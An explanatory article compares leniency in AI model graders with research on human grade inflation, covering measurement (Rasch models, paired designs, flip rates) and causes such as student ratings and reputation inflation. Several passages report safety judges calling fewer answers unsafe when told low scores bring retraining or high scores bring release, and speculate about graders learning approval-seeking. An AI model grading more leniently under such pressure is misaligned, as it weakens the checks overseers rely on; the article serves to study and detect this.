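# Do AI graders become more lenient, and what does research on grade inflation predict?

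## What is leniency in a grader, and how is it measured?

A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model used to score or judge a piece of work, such as a school essay, a research paper, a computer program or another language model's answer. A grader is lenient when it gives a higher score or a milder verdict than the work merits under the stated standard, and severe when it errs the other way. Professional human markers make both errors. Grade inflation occurs when average grades in a school system or university rise but the quality of the work does not. Researchers have long studied it in human teachers, so teachers are the obvious comparison for models that now do some of the same marking.

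The comparison needs some care, because "lenient" covers several different things and a grader can show one of them without the others.

### How a model grader works

The grader receives a single block of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template. It first tells the grader to write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The rubric follows, with a description of work at each score, and then the original question and the answer to be graded. Some versions add a reference answer worth full marks.

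Other graders return only a pass or a fail, or read two answers and pick the better one. A pass/fail grader can be lenient on every piece of work, but its results don't show how far each piece was from the pass mark. A grader that picks the better of two answers has to reject one, so it can only show favouritism, not leniency towards all answers.

AI developers use these scores to rank models on public leaderboards. They also use them in training, where a grader's preferences stand in for human feedback, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader overrates. Some companies use the scores to decide whether to release a new version of a product, a practice that *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines. Some graders only monitor output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 of them at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products millions of teachers use.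 They flag output that fails on student safety, tone, teaching value or structure.

### Level, cue and drift

In the simplest sense, a lenient grader marks everything, or nearly everything, too high. Establishing this requires a measure of what the work deserves, and the best one available is usually a set of human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the models scored the essays lower than the human markers did on average, and the most lenient and harshest models differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The human scores came from public essay-correction websites, and the data do not show who marked which essay. The finding that most of the models are harsher than people is therefore only as reliable as those websites' marking. The 219-point gap does not depend on their marking,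 because it compares the models with each other.

Most checks of model graders would have missed that gap. Developers tend to report how well a grader's scores correlate with human scores, and correlation measures only whether two graders rank the work similarly. Subtracting 100 points from every essay's score wouldn't change it. Sunkavalli's 12 models all correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, which makes them look nearly interchangeable.

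Leniency can also mean raising a score in response to an irrelevant cue, one that has no bearing on the quality of the work. A grader can do this even if its average level is fine or harsh. An identity cue is information about who wrote the work, such as a person's name, an institution or the name of a model. Social framing is information about stakes, feelings or other people's opinions. Rapport is a friendly or cooperative history between the grader and the one being graded. All three have close counterparts in human grading. Blind grading, which removes the author's identity, is the traditional defence against identity cues.

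Two further biases are more specific to models. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own writing, or its model family's, above equally good writing by others. It may work through style alone, so removing the author's name may not eliminate it. Self-attribution bias is a grader's tendency to judge an item more leniently when the conversation presents it as the grader's own earlier output, whether or not the grader wrote it.

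Leniency drift is a change towards leniency over time, over a series of items or over a relationship, while the standard stays the same. An examiner may grade the eightieth script of the day more leniently than the first. A model's grading can change as earlier gradings accumulate in a long conversation, or when the company that hosts the model replaces it with a new version (Sunkavalli's scores shifted at each of five version changes). Detecting drift requires giving the grader the same work, or work of known quality, at different times. A rising average alone doesn't prove drift, because the work may have improved.

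### The examiners' equation

Exam researchers have a standard way to pull these things apart, the many-facet Rasch model. It extends the test theory of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch to cases where somebody has to judge the answers, and it dates from 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in the form that examiners use, which in words comes to:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \text{ability} - \text{item difficulty} - \text{grader severity} - \text{step difficulty}$$

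$P_k$ is the probability that this grader gives this piece of work the score $k$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the score just below. The left side is therefore the log-odds of getting $k$ rather than $k-1$. Ability is the quality the test is meant to measure. Item difficulty accounts for some questions being harder than others, and step difficulty accounts for the possibility that going from 4 to 5 is harder than going from 2 to 3. Each grader has a single severity value.

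If ability minus the two difficulties is 1 for a piece of work, a grader with severity 0.5 gives it log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance of getting the higher of the two scores. A grader with severity −0.5 gives the same work log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance. Because the model estimates all these values together, an examiner who happens to get weak scripts does not appear harsh as a result, as long as the graders overlap on enough of the work.

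Nothing in the equation requires the grader to be human. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted it to nine language models that rated the hatefulness of social media comments on a ten-question form. They also show how to make room for a cue, which is to subtract one more term:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \text{ability} - \text{item difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{step difficulty} - \beta_{jm}$$

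The term $\beta_{jm}$ is the extra severity of grader $j$ under condition $m$. If $m$ is "the prompt names a famous author" and $\beta$ comes out at −0.4, the grader is 0.4 more lenient towards that author than it otherwise is. Drift works the same way, with a term for grader $j$ in period $t$. If that term falls from one period to the next, the grader is getting more lenient. (In Sachdeva and Boudol's own study the condition was the group that a comment attacked, and 82 of 126 such terms differed significantly from zero. The target of an insult is part of the comment, though, so this isn't an irrelevant cue in the way that an author's name is.)

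Sachdeva and Boudol also used a cruder method, estimating severity twice and comparing the results. When they reversed the order of the ten questions, severity changed significantly in four of the nine models, the four that scored lowest on an index of general capability. In the worst case, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next higher rating fell by almost half.

All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning that they tended to give higher scores. On this form, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so the models judged comments more harshly than that rater did. Whenever a scale counts faults, low "severity" in the equation means harshness in the ordinary sense.

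Severity is also measured relative to a zero point, so two groups of graders can be compared only if they share one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one Rasch model to human graders of text summaries and a separate one to model graders. Its severity estimates show who is strict within each group, but they can't show on their own whether the models are stricter than the people. Sachdeva and Boudol put the models on the human scale by fixing the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human data.

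More seriously, the basic model treats all graders as equally consistent. It describes them only by severity, so it cannot represent the difference between a grader who sorts good work from bad very sharply and one who gives out scores almost at random. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, multiply the gap between ability and the various difficulties by a discrimination factor, which depends on both the grader and the question. When the factor is large, small differences in quality change the score a lot, and when it is near zero, quality hardly matters. Their model also lets discrimination change over a run of ratings, and lets one person's score depend on the quality of the person rated just before, so a grader's tiredness and a reaction to a brilliant previous candidate affect the estimates differently.

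A statistical model with more terms needs more data. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) tested Rasch-based checks for drift on simulated examiners. The checks were useful for finding examiners whose marking was out of line early or late in a session, but they detected gradual practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when the effect was very large. A study that finds no drift in a few hundred human ratings may therefore have had little chance of detecting it. Drift is easier to study in AI graders, because they can mark the same thousand essays as many times as researchers need.

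### Grading the same work twice

An experimenter can measure whether a cue changes a score without knowing what score the work deserves. In a paired design, the grader scores each item once without the cue and once with it, and everything else stays the same. The verdict shift is the average difference between the two scores over all the items. In the Rasch equation, ability, the difficulties and the grader's ordinary severity are the same both times, so they cancel and only the effect of the cue remains.

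Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, applied the design to graders that label answers safe or unsafe. With $v_i = 1$ for an "unsafe" verdict on answer $i$ and 0 for a "safe" one, the shift in percentage points is

$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{cue}} - v_i^{\text{no cue}}\right)$$

One experiment measured leniency by verdict shift, the change in the percentage of answers a grader calls unsafe when its instructions mention consequences. A negative shift means leniency, because the grader called fewer answers unsafe. (With ordinary marks, where high is good, a lenient shift would be positive.) The researchers fixed a set of 1,520 answers before grading began, and three models graded each answer under four sets of standing instructions. One set didn't mention consequences. The others each added a single sentence, such as one saying that high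 scores would lead to the graded model's release to millions of users. The largest shift came with that sentence, when the share of a group of borderline answers that DeepSeek-R1-32B called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, a verdict shift of −9.8 points.

The design is strong, but the comparison version had no extra sentence, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of what the added words meant from the effect of adding text. A neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, would have solved this. The problem matters because Gupta and colleagues reasoned that the sentence about release should have made the graders stricter, but it mostly moved them in the same direction as the threats did.

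Because the verdict shift is an average, it can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If a cue turns ten verdicts out of a hundred from fail to pass and another ten from pass to fail, the verdict shift is zero, although a fifth of the verdicts have changed. For this reason, researchers often report the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed. But many graders are somewhat random and would change a few verdicts on a second reading even without a cue. These random changes tend to cancel out in the verdict shift but add up in the flip rate. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that a grader is unstable, but the verdict shift is needed to show that it has become more lenient.

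### A moved pass mark and lost discrimination

If a cue makes a grader accept more work, the grader may have lowered its pass mark while still telling good work from bad as well as before. Or it may have lost discrimination, which is how well its scores separate good work from bad, whatever their average level. Either change produces false passes, meaning bad or incomplete work that the grader accepts.

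Imagine a grader that accepts 80% of good work and 20% of bad work, and two ways in which it could go wrong:

| | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark lowered, discrimination unchanged | 93% | 40% |
| Discrimination weakened | 60% | 40% |

In both cases, an auditor who tests the grader only on bad work sees false passes double from 20% to 40%. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor also has to test it on good work. The difference matters because a stricter pass mark would return the grader in the top row to passing 80% of good work and 20% of bad work, but no pass mark would do that for the grader in the bottom row.

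Graders can change their pass mark when instructed to. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric with a more lenient one, and between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. At least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe. The graders were following a new stated standard, so this isn't leniency in the sense defined above. But it shows that a model's pass mark can move, so it is worth asking whether a sad story or a famous name can move it too.

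A grader can also fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones because it lacks the knowledge to judge them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), model graders scored benchmark answers that the experimenters already knew to be correct or wrong. On a five-point scale, correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages became 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap more than doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30. Without it, wrong answers scored about 0.7 points higher, which would look like leniency on its own. But correct answers also scored about a point lower, because uncertainty pulled both averages towards the middle of the scale.

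Real graders usually have some of both problems. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for the Brazilian essays and tested Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model that marks harshly. Before any correction, 56% of all essays were false fails, meaning that the model's score failed them but the human score passed them, and 1% were false passes. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average. False fails dropped to 10%, and false passes rose to 16%. The correction removed most of the errors caused by the misplaced pass mark. The remaining 26% of essays that were misclassified reflect the model's disagreement with the human scores about *which* essays are better, and some of that disagreement must be error in the human scores.

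Even a grader's average score is a poor guide to how much work it accepts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares model graders with workers' own ratings of AI output on a nine-point scale. One grader's scores averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', but with acceptance set at 7 or higher, it accepted 78.4% of the work while the workers accepted 61.1%. The cause was score compression, the bunching of scores in a narrow band. This grader's scores bunched close to the threshold, so a tiny difference in the mean put much more work above it.

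If a pass/fail grader accepts a share $a$ of good work and a share $b$ of bad work, a true improvement in the proportion of good work raises its pass rate by $a - b$ times as much. A 10-point improvement therefore appears as 6 points with the healthy grader above, and as only 2 with the grader whose discrimination has weakened. This shrinkage affects everyone equally, and dividing by $a - b$ corrects it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* points out that the dangerous case is a grader whose error rates differ between the two groups being compared. Suppose half the work in each group is good, and the grader accepts 80% of good work and 20% of bad work in one group, but 93% and 40% in the other. The pass rates are then 50% and 66.5%, a gap of 16.5 points between groups of identical quality. Grading more work only makes this false result look more certain.

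Correcting a grader's severity can also make it miss real failures. MagicSchool's graders once flagged so much harmless output that only 0.6% of flags pointed to a real problem. Russell reports that softer rubrics, a better choice of models and a rule that repeated runs must all agree on a fail raised this to 49%, and that the graders still caught every case in a set of artificial, egregious failures. This is good evidence that the graders had been stricter than they needed to be to catch the worst failures. It is weaker evidence about borderline failures, which a more lenient grader would be more likely to miss.

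### Ceilings and floors

The limits of a grading scale can create an apparent difference between groups when a grader becomes equally generous to everyone. Suppose a cue makes a grader want to add one point to every essay's score on a 10-point scale. An essay that would have scored 6 gets 7, but one that would have scored 9.5 can only get 10, a gain of half a point. If the first essay is typical of students and the second of professors, an auditor who compares average gains will find that the cue helps students twice as much. The auditor may then attribute the difference to sympathy for students, even though the grader was applying the same one-point increase to both groups.

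This problem affects model graders in practice. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that their scores tend to crowd near the top of the scale, with many ties. A partial remedy is the Tobit model, which treats a score at the limit as "this high or higher" and estimates how far the underlying opinion moved. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies it to human attitudes towards policy risks. In one of its two studies, the treatment raised the share of people at the very top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary ones. In the other study, the correction gave no sign that a ceiling had hidden anything. Researchers should therefore check for a ceiling before using it to explain a small effect.

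Percentages are also bounded, so the same change in severity moves them less near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that borderline answers are the most open to influence. When one of their graders, Qwen2.5-72B, was warned that low scores would lead to retraining, its share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 6 points for borderline answers (38.7% to 32.7%) and by only 1.3 points for overtly harmful ones (96.0% to 94.7%). In log-odds, the unit of the Rasch equation, those falls are 0.26 and 0.30. For perfectly good answers, where the rate went from 10% to 7.3%, the fall is 0.34. Borderline answers therefore show the largest fall in percentage points but the smallest in log-odds. The reversed order is weak evidence, because 1.3 points is two answers out of 150. But for this grader and this warning, the figures are consistent with a single small drop in severity across all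 answers. The percentages still matter to someone who runs the grader, because more borderline verdicts changed, but log-odds are a better starting point for explaining why they changed.

A grader's own habits can distort scores at the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment by comparing scores in treatment and control conversations. Two model graders ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), but one rarely gave a 0, and its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with the other's 0.289. With less of the scale in use, treatment effects shrank, and for the two Claude chatbots they turned negative. A raised floor can shrink a difference to zero but can't by itself reverse it, so there must have been another cause. According to *CoMPASS*, the likely cause is that this grader applied a rubric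 clause about context to all behaviours, when it was meant for only one group of them.

A related mistake is to treat scores as evenly spaced, as though the step from 1 to 2 were the same size as the step from 4 to 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this distorts estimates of effects and that more data cannot correct the distortion. The Rasch equation includes step difficulties to account for uneven spacing.

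### Rubric order and score labels

With model graders, a wider scale may not fix ceilings, because the scale itself affects the score. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) finds that a rating scale's format and range affect both how far scores move and what they mean. In open models, more reasoning before the answer reduced these effects.

Small changes to how a rubric is presented can change an AI grader's scores. Li and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on four sets of answers, keeping the answers fixed and altering only the rubric's presentation. When the rubric ran from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed between 20% and 24% of its scores, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, changed between 32% and 46%. Replacing numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. In the most extreme case, using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's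 scores on one set of answers. Most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score, it moved it by a little over one point on average.

These flip rates measure how often scores changed, not in which direction, so they don't show whether the graders became more lenient. Overall, the graders seem not to have. Li and colleagues also looked at the distribution of scores and found that order and labels didn't change its general shape, except for Qwen3-8B. Each model kept its own scoring tendencies. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave the top score to more than half of the answers under the standard rubric. A reference answer marked 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores on two of the sets, but the new scores agreed better with human ones. In several models, a reference answer marked 1 to 4 tended to pull other scores towards its own.

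Li and colleagues switched off the graders' randomness to reduce chance variation in the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a stricter control. It reverses the scale, so that the best work gets the lowest number, then converts the scores back and measures how far they differ from the originals. It counts this difference as an effect of the numbering only where it exceeds the difference found when the same grader scores the same work twice on an unchanged scale. Any test for leniency must likewise keep the rubric's wording, order and labels fixed. If they change along with the author's name, or between one year's grading and the next, the rubric change could be what caused the difference in scores.

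## Why have human grades risen?

Grades at American colleges have risen for most of the past century. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, dates the start of the rise to the 1930s and 1940s. Grades jumped in the 1960s and levelled off in the 1970s. Since then, the grade point average (GPA) has climbed by 0.10 to 0.15 points a decade on the usual four-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, put the rise since the mid-1980s at 0.48 points in high schools and 0.35 in colleges. The average GPA at four-year public and nonprofit colleges rose by more than 16% between 1990 and 2020, according to US Department of Education figures in Fortune (2026).

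Harvard is an extreme case with unusually good records. Claybaugh (2025), the dean of undergraduate education, reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that A's made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. (Stroebe's figure of 46% for 1996–97 presumably includes A-minuses.) The share of A's rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster in the late 2010s, spiked during the year of remote teaching, and then leveled off. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* gives a higher figure for 2025, two-thirds, because it counts only letter grades. It also reports that the median GPA at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years. After Claybaugh's report, the share of A's fell to 53.4% in the fall of 2025 (Bilger, 2026), and in May 2026 the faculty voted to cap it.

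### Inflation or better students?

Researchers usually tell inflation from real improvement by comparing grades with test scores that teachers don't control. Denning and colleagues found that the average high school GPA in Los Angeles rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between 2004 and 2013. It rose by 0.23 among students with average scores on a state test, and by 0.34 among those who scored more than three standard deviations above average. But Denning and colleagues standardise test scores within each year, so an average student in 2013 may have known more than an average student in 2004. They put more weight on the top students because those students are unlikely to have improved much.

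Other national evidence supports this. Stroebe notes that average scores on the SAT, the main college entrance test, fell by 5% between 1969 and 1993, and that the time students spent on academic work fell from 40 hours a week in 1960 to 27 in 2003. At Harvard, however, students reported 6.30 hours of work outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. Some of Harvard's extra A's may therefore be deserved, but a 14% increase in work seems unlikely to explain a 50% increase in A's.

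The average grade can also rise because students move to courses that were always easy, even if no teacher changes standards. Looking at grades within individual courses separates this effect from changes in teachers' standards. Claybaugh reports that most Harvard courses follow the same upward pattern as the college, so course switching can't explain the whole rise there.

### Teachers who need good evaluations

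According to Stroebe, 29% of American colleges had students rate their teachers at the end of a course in 1973, and 94% did in 2010. Deans usually treat these ratings as their main evidence about someone's teaching. Stroebe argues that this inflates grades because many students want good grades for little work and give higher ratings to teachers who offer them. Teachers need high ratings for tenure and pay rises, so they mark more leniently and assign less work, especially if their department expects them to score above its average.

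Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, turn the argument into a model. A professor chooses the average grade $\bar g$ for a class. A higher $\bar g$ improves the evaluation $v$ but reduces the time $t$ that students spend studying, because they can get the same grade with less effort. The professor's best choice satisfies

$$u_v\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial \bar g} = -\,u_t\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial \bar g}$$

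Here $u_v$ is how much the professor values a slightly better evaluation, and $u_t$ is how much the professor values slightly more studying. If the college attaches more weight to evaluations, $u_v$ rises, and the professor raises grades until the two sides are equal again. Pressure to publish also pushes grades up, because generous marking improves evaluations without taking time away from research, as preparing better classes would.

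All this assumes that grades affect ratings. It is well established that courses with higher expected grades get higher ratings, but there are several possible reasons. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, looked for patterns that would tell these apart, using data from hundreds of courses at the University of Washington. They found four:

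- Within a single class, students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings, although they all had the same teacher.
- Ratings depended more on how the expected grade compared with a student's usual grades than on the grade itself.
- Within a class, students who expected higher grades also gave better ratings to the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of the teacher's voice and the classroom facilities.
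- Students reported doing less work in courses where they expected higher grades.

The table shows which of these patterns each theory can explain, in Greenwald and Gillmore's judgment.

| Theory | Same class | Relative grade | Handwriting etc. | Less work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teaching raises both grades and ratings | No | No | No | No |
| Generally keen students earn high grades and give high ratings | Yes | No | No | No |
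| Interest in a particular course raises both | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Students credit themselves for high grades and blame the teacher for low ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Students reward lenient marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Greenwald and Gillmore estimate that a teacher who moved from one standard deviation below the university's average grade to one above it could rise from the 31st to the 69th percentile of student ratings. Kotchen and Love describe a 1983 experiment by Chacko that supports a causal effect of generous grading on ratings. One professor taught two sections of the same course and graded one more generously, and that section's ratings were 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

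### Or did the students learn more?

Defenders of student ratings argue that good teachers' students learn more, and so earn higher grades and give higher ratings. Two of them, Marsh and Roche, objected that Greenwald and Gillmore had inferred a cause from correlations and had measured expected grades rather than leniency. They also argued that comparing students within one class can't show how lenient and strict teachers differ. This last objection is fair for the handwriting result, which appeared only within classes, but it doesn't apply to the workload result, which compares whole courses.

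The learning theory has a more direct test. Some large courses have many sections with different teachers but the same final exam, so if students recognise good teaching, the sections that rate their teachers highly should do better on the exam. Cohen's 1981 review of 67 such comparisons found a correlation of .43 between ratings and exam results, which was long the best evidence for the ratings. Stroebe describes how later research undermined it. Many of the studies covered very few sections, and those studies tended to report the highest correlations. A 2017 review of 97 studies by Uttl and colleagues found a correlation of .12 after correcting for this, and −.06 when it included only studies that controlled for students' prior ability. A French study with 1,177 sections found .04. Uttl and colleagues later showed that the correlation averaged .58 in 15 studies whose authors had ties to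 companies selling rating systems, and .18 in the other 82.

Teachers may raise scores even on a common exam by drilling their students for it, so some researchers look at performance in the next course. Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students in 2,820 course sections at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. According to Stroebe, students of highly rated teachers did better in the current course but worse in later, more advanced ones. Four of five similar studies found the same, and the fifth found no relationship.

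Because students were randomly assigned, stronger students could not have chosen particular teachers. But the highly rated teachers may not have marked leniently, since drilling for the exam would produce the same pattern. A study at the US Naval Academy addresses leniency more directly. Students there were also randomly assigned, and Denning and colleagues report that instructors who gave higher grades tended to harm students' performance in follow-on courses.

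The evidence is therefore quite strong that high ratings are a poor sign of learning, and fairly strong that grades influence ratings. It is less certain how much of the rise in grades this explains. Claybaugh reports that at Harvard, grades only weakly predict a teacher's ratings and workload doesn't predict them at all. But Harvard's faculty believe otherwise, and a teacher who wrongly expects strict marking to lower their ratings still has a reason to be lenient.

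### Schools that want their graduates to look good

Employers and graduate schools use grades to choose between applicants, so a college may gain by making its weaker graduates hard to identify. Boleslavsky and Cotton model this as a game between two schools in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (2012). Each school first invests in teaching, which sets the probability $q$ that its graduate has high ability. It then chooses a grading policy, anywhere from perfectly accurate grades to an A for everyone. Finally, an employer who knows both schools' quality and grading policies reads one transcript from each and hires the graduate who seems more likely to have high ability.

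If 40% of a school's graduates are able, the employer's estimates of their chances of being able must average 40%, however the school grades. But the school can choose how those estimates are spread out. Suppose both schools have $q = 0.4$ and grade accurately, so that each wins half the time. One school then switches to giving everyone an A. The employer now gives its graduate a 40% chance of being able, which is enough to win whenever the other school's transcript shows that its graduate is weak. That happens 60% of the time, so the school that still grades accurately wins only 40% of the time.

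In equilibrium, both schools make their grades less informative. With $q = 0.4$, the employer's estimate of the chance that a graduate is able is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 80%, so even a graduate with the best transcript has a one-in-five chance of being weak. The employer gets an able graduate 53% of the time, compared with 64% under accurate grading.

In the model, blurred grades can make schools teach better. Under accurate grading, raising quality $q$ by one percentage point raises a school's chance of winning by half a percentage point. Under blurred grading, when both schools start at 0.4, it raises the chance by 1.25 points, because a better school can give out more good transcripts before the employer discounts them. Boleslavsky and Cotton assume that each increase in quality costs more than the last. If two equal schools each face a cost of $q^2$, they choose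 $q = 0.5$ under blurred grading and 0.25 under accurate grading. With blurred grades, the employer then gets an able graduate 67% of the time instead of 44%, despite having worse information.

The game has only one round, so it is better at explaining why schools blur grades than why grades keep rising. The motive does seem to be real. Fortune reports that Princeton limited A-range grades to 35% in 2004 and dropped the policy a decade later, after critics said it hurt students competing for jobs and graduate places. The loss of information is also real. Claybaugh writes that admissions committees increasingly tell Harvard its students are hard to distinguish, and that some of Harvard's own prize committees rely on confidential letters to choose between students with identical GPAs.

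### Courses that compete for students

Students also affect grades by choosing which courses to take. In one study that Stroebe reviews, students choosing between a course averaging A-minus and one averaging B were twice as likely to pick the A-minus course. Another study found that students who got a B in introductory economics and didn't plan to major in it were 18% less likely to take a second economics course than those who got an A.

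Cornell University unintentionally tested this when it decided in 1998 to publish the median grade of every course. It hoped that students would feel freer to take strictly graded courses if their transcripts showed how strict the grading was. The share of courses with a median of A then rose by 16%, and the share of students enrolling in them rose by 42%. Most of the increase in enrolment came from students of average or lower ability. The top fifth by SAT score were less drawn to the easy courses.

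Students' enrolment choices raise average grades even if teachers' standards don't change, and they can also lead teachers to lower their standards. Claybaugh explains that at Harvard, a course with good enrolment guarantees teaching jobs for graduate students and may bring the department more faculty positions. A teacher who marks strictly while everyone else is lenient risks losing these. Stroebe reports much less inflation in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and suggests that teachers in those fields agree more on what a course must cover and have less freedom to make it easier.

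### Raters who don't want to do harm

Teachers may dislike giving low grades even when they gain nothing from giving high ones. Stroebe notes that people often attribute the jump in college grades in the 1960s to the Vietnam War, because failing students could lose their draft protection. Harvard spent the past decade or so reminding its faculty that many students were stressed, poorly prepared or dealing with family difficulties. According to Claybaugh, many teachers were unsure how to help, so they became more lenient.

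A wish to avoid harm explains why grades are too high, but not why they continue to rise. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, propose a reason, based on a website where employers hire freelancers and rate their work. The share of ratings that were a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The harm a rating does depends on what is normal. When a third of workers get five stars, four stars is respectable, but when most workers get five, four stars puts off future employers. An employer who doesn't want to hurt a decent worker must then give five stars, which raises the norm further.

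Filippas and colleagues checked whether ratings had risen because the work had improved. They used written comments as a measure of satisfaction less prone to inflation than stars. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more positive, but by much less than the stars, and lower standards accounted for more than half of the rise in ratings. The same stock sentences also came with more stars in later years.

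In something close to an experiment, the website also spent ten months asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The website then began to show future employers averages of the private ratings, in batches so that workers couldn't easily tell who had given which rating. The private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

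The batches gave employers a good deal of protection against retaliation by workers, so fear of it is unlikely to be the only cause. Some employers said in surveys that they didn't want to harm the worker. Filippas and colleagues report in the 2022 version of their paper that ratings rose in five online marketplaces. They expect less inflation when ratings are less personal, such as when customers rate a product rather than a person.

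### What lenient grading does to students

Lenient grades might be harmless, or might even encourage students who would otherwise give up. Denning and colleagues tested this with records of 868,217 high school students in Los Angeles and of students in Maryland's public high schools, whom they could follow into college and work. For each mathematics and English teacher, they estimated how much higher the grades were than the students' records would predict:

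$$\text{grade} = \beta_1(\text{this year's test score}) + \beta_2(\text{last year's grade}) + \cdots + \text{teacher effect} + \text{error}$$

The dots stand for earlier test scores, absences, suspensions and other controls. Denning and colleagues call the teacher effect mean grade inflation, and it is roughly the opposite of severity in the examiners' equation. They also estimated passing grade inflation, which is how much more likely a teacher is to give a student a D or better than the same records would predict. The two measures are highly correlated in Los Angeles (0.86) but less so in Maryland (about 0.36), where few students fail.

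Mean grade inflation hurt students. In Los Angeles, a year with teachers one standard deviation more lenient lowered the next year's test scores by 0.024 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.021 in English. These effects are small, but the one in mathematics is about a fifth as large as the effect of having teachers one standard deviation better at raising test scores. Such a year also lowered the chance of finishing high school within five years, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. In Maryland, it lowered college enrolment in the year after high school by 0.6 percentage points and annual earnings over the first six years by about $56 to $145.

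Passing-grade inflation had no effect on later test scores. It lowered the share of students who had to repeat a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and slightly raised high school graduation. It also led more students to start two-year degrees but fewer to complete four-year ones. A pass can keep a struggling student in school, whereas lenient grading across the whole scale gives every student less reason to study. This fits another study that Stroebe cites, in which a one-point rise in the expected grade was associated with 0.94 fewer hours of study a week across nearly 8,000 college classes.

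Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher whose mean grade inflation is one standard deviation higher costs a single year's students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. This assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years lasts for a whole career, which nobody has yet observed.

Schools didn't assign these students to teachers at random, so the teachers who seemed lenient might have had different students, or teaching skills that the tests miss. Denning and colleagues found almost no sign that their measures of leniency reflected differences in students' earlier records. They also argue that if hidden skill or better classmates explained why a teacher seemed lenient, that teacher's students should have done better the following year, but they did worse.

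### What should happen with model graders?

A model grader lacks the incentives that may make human graders lenient, such as winning tenure, filling a course and avoiding complaints from students. It could still have learned leniency in training, because developers train many models on human approval, and much of the text that models learn from was written by people who did face these pressures.

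If an AI grader has learned to seek approval, it should give higher marks when the author is the person it is talking to, or seems to hope for a good result, than when it marks the same work for a third party. If it has learned to avoid harm, its scores should rise when a low one would make somebody lose a job or a university place. A test modeled on the freelancers' website would have a grader score the same work twice, once for a private file and once for a public record that affects the author. The public score should be higher, and the written comments should change less than the score.

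The evidence on human grading also predicts that scores will bunch near the top and carry less information. Model graders' scores often bunch there, but this is weak support because it happens even when the prompt mentions no author or stakes. A better test is whether adding an author and stakes to the prompt increases the bunching.

Freelancers' ratings spiral upward only if raters know what scores others usually give. A model that marks every essay in a new conversation doesn't see other graders' scores, so its standards shouldn't slip from one essay to the next. They could slip if it sees earlier scores, or if a developer trains the next model on them. Boleslavsky and Cotton's argument applies more to whoever chooses the grader than to the grader itself. A company that publishes its own model's results has a motive to pick a generous grader, much as a school has a motive to grade its own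 students generously.

These explanations predict how a grader's scores will change when the pressure changes. They don't predict that models will be lenient in general, so the low marks that most models gave the Brazilian essays don't count against any of them.

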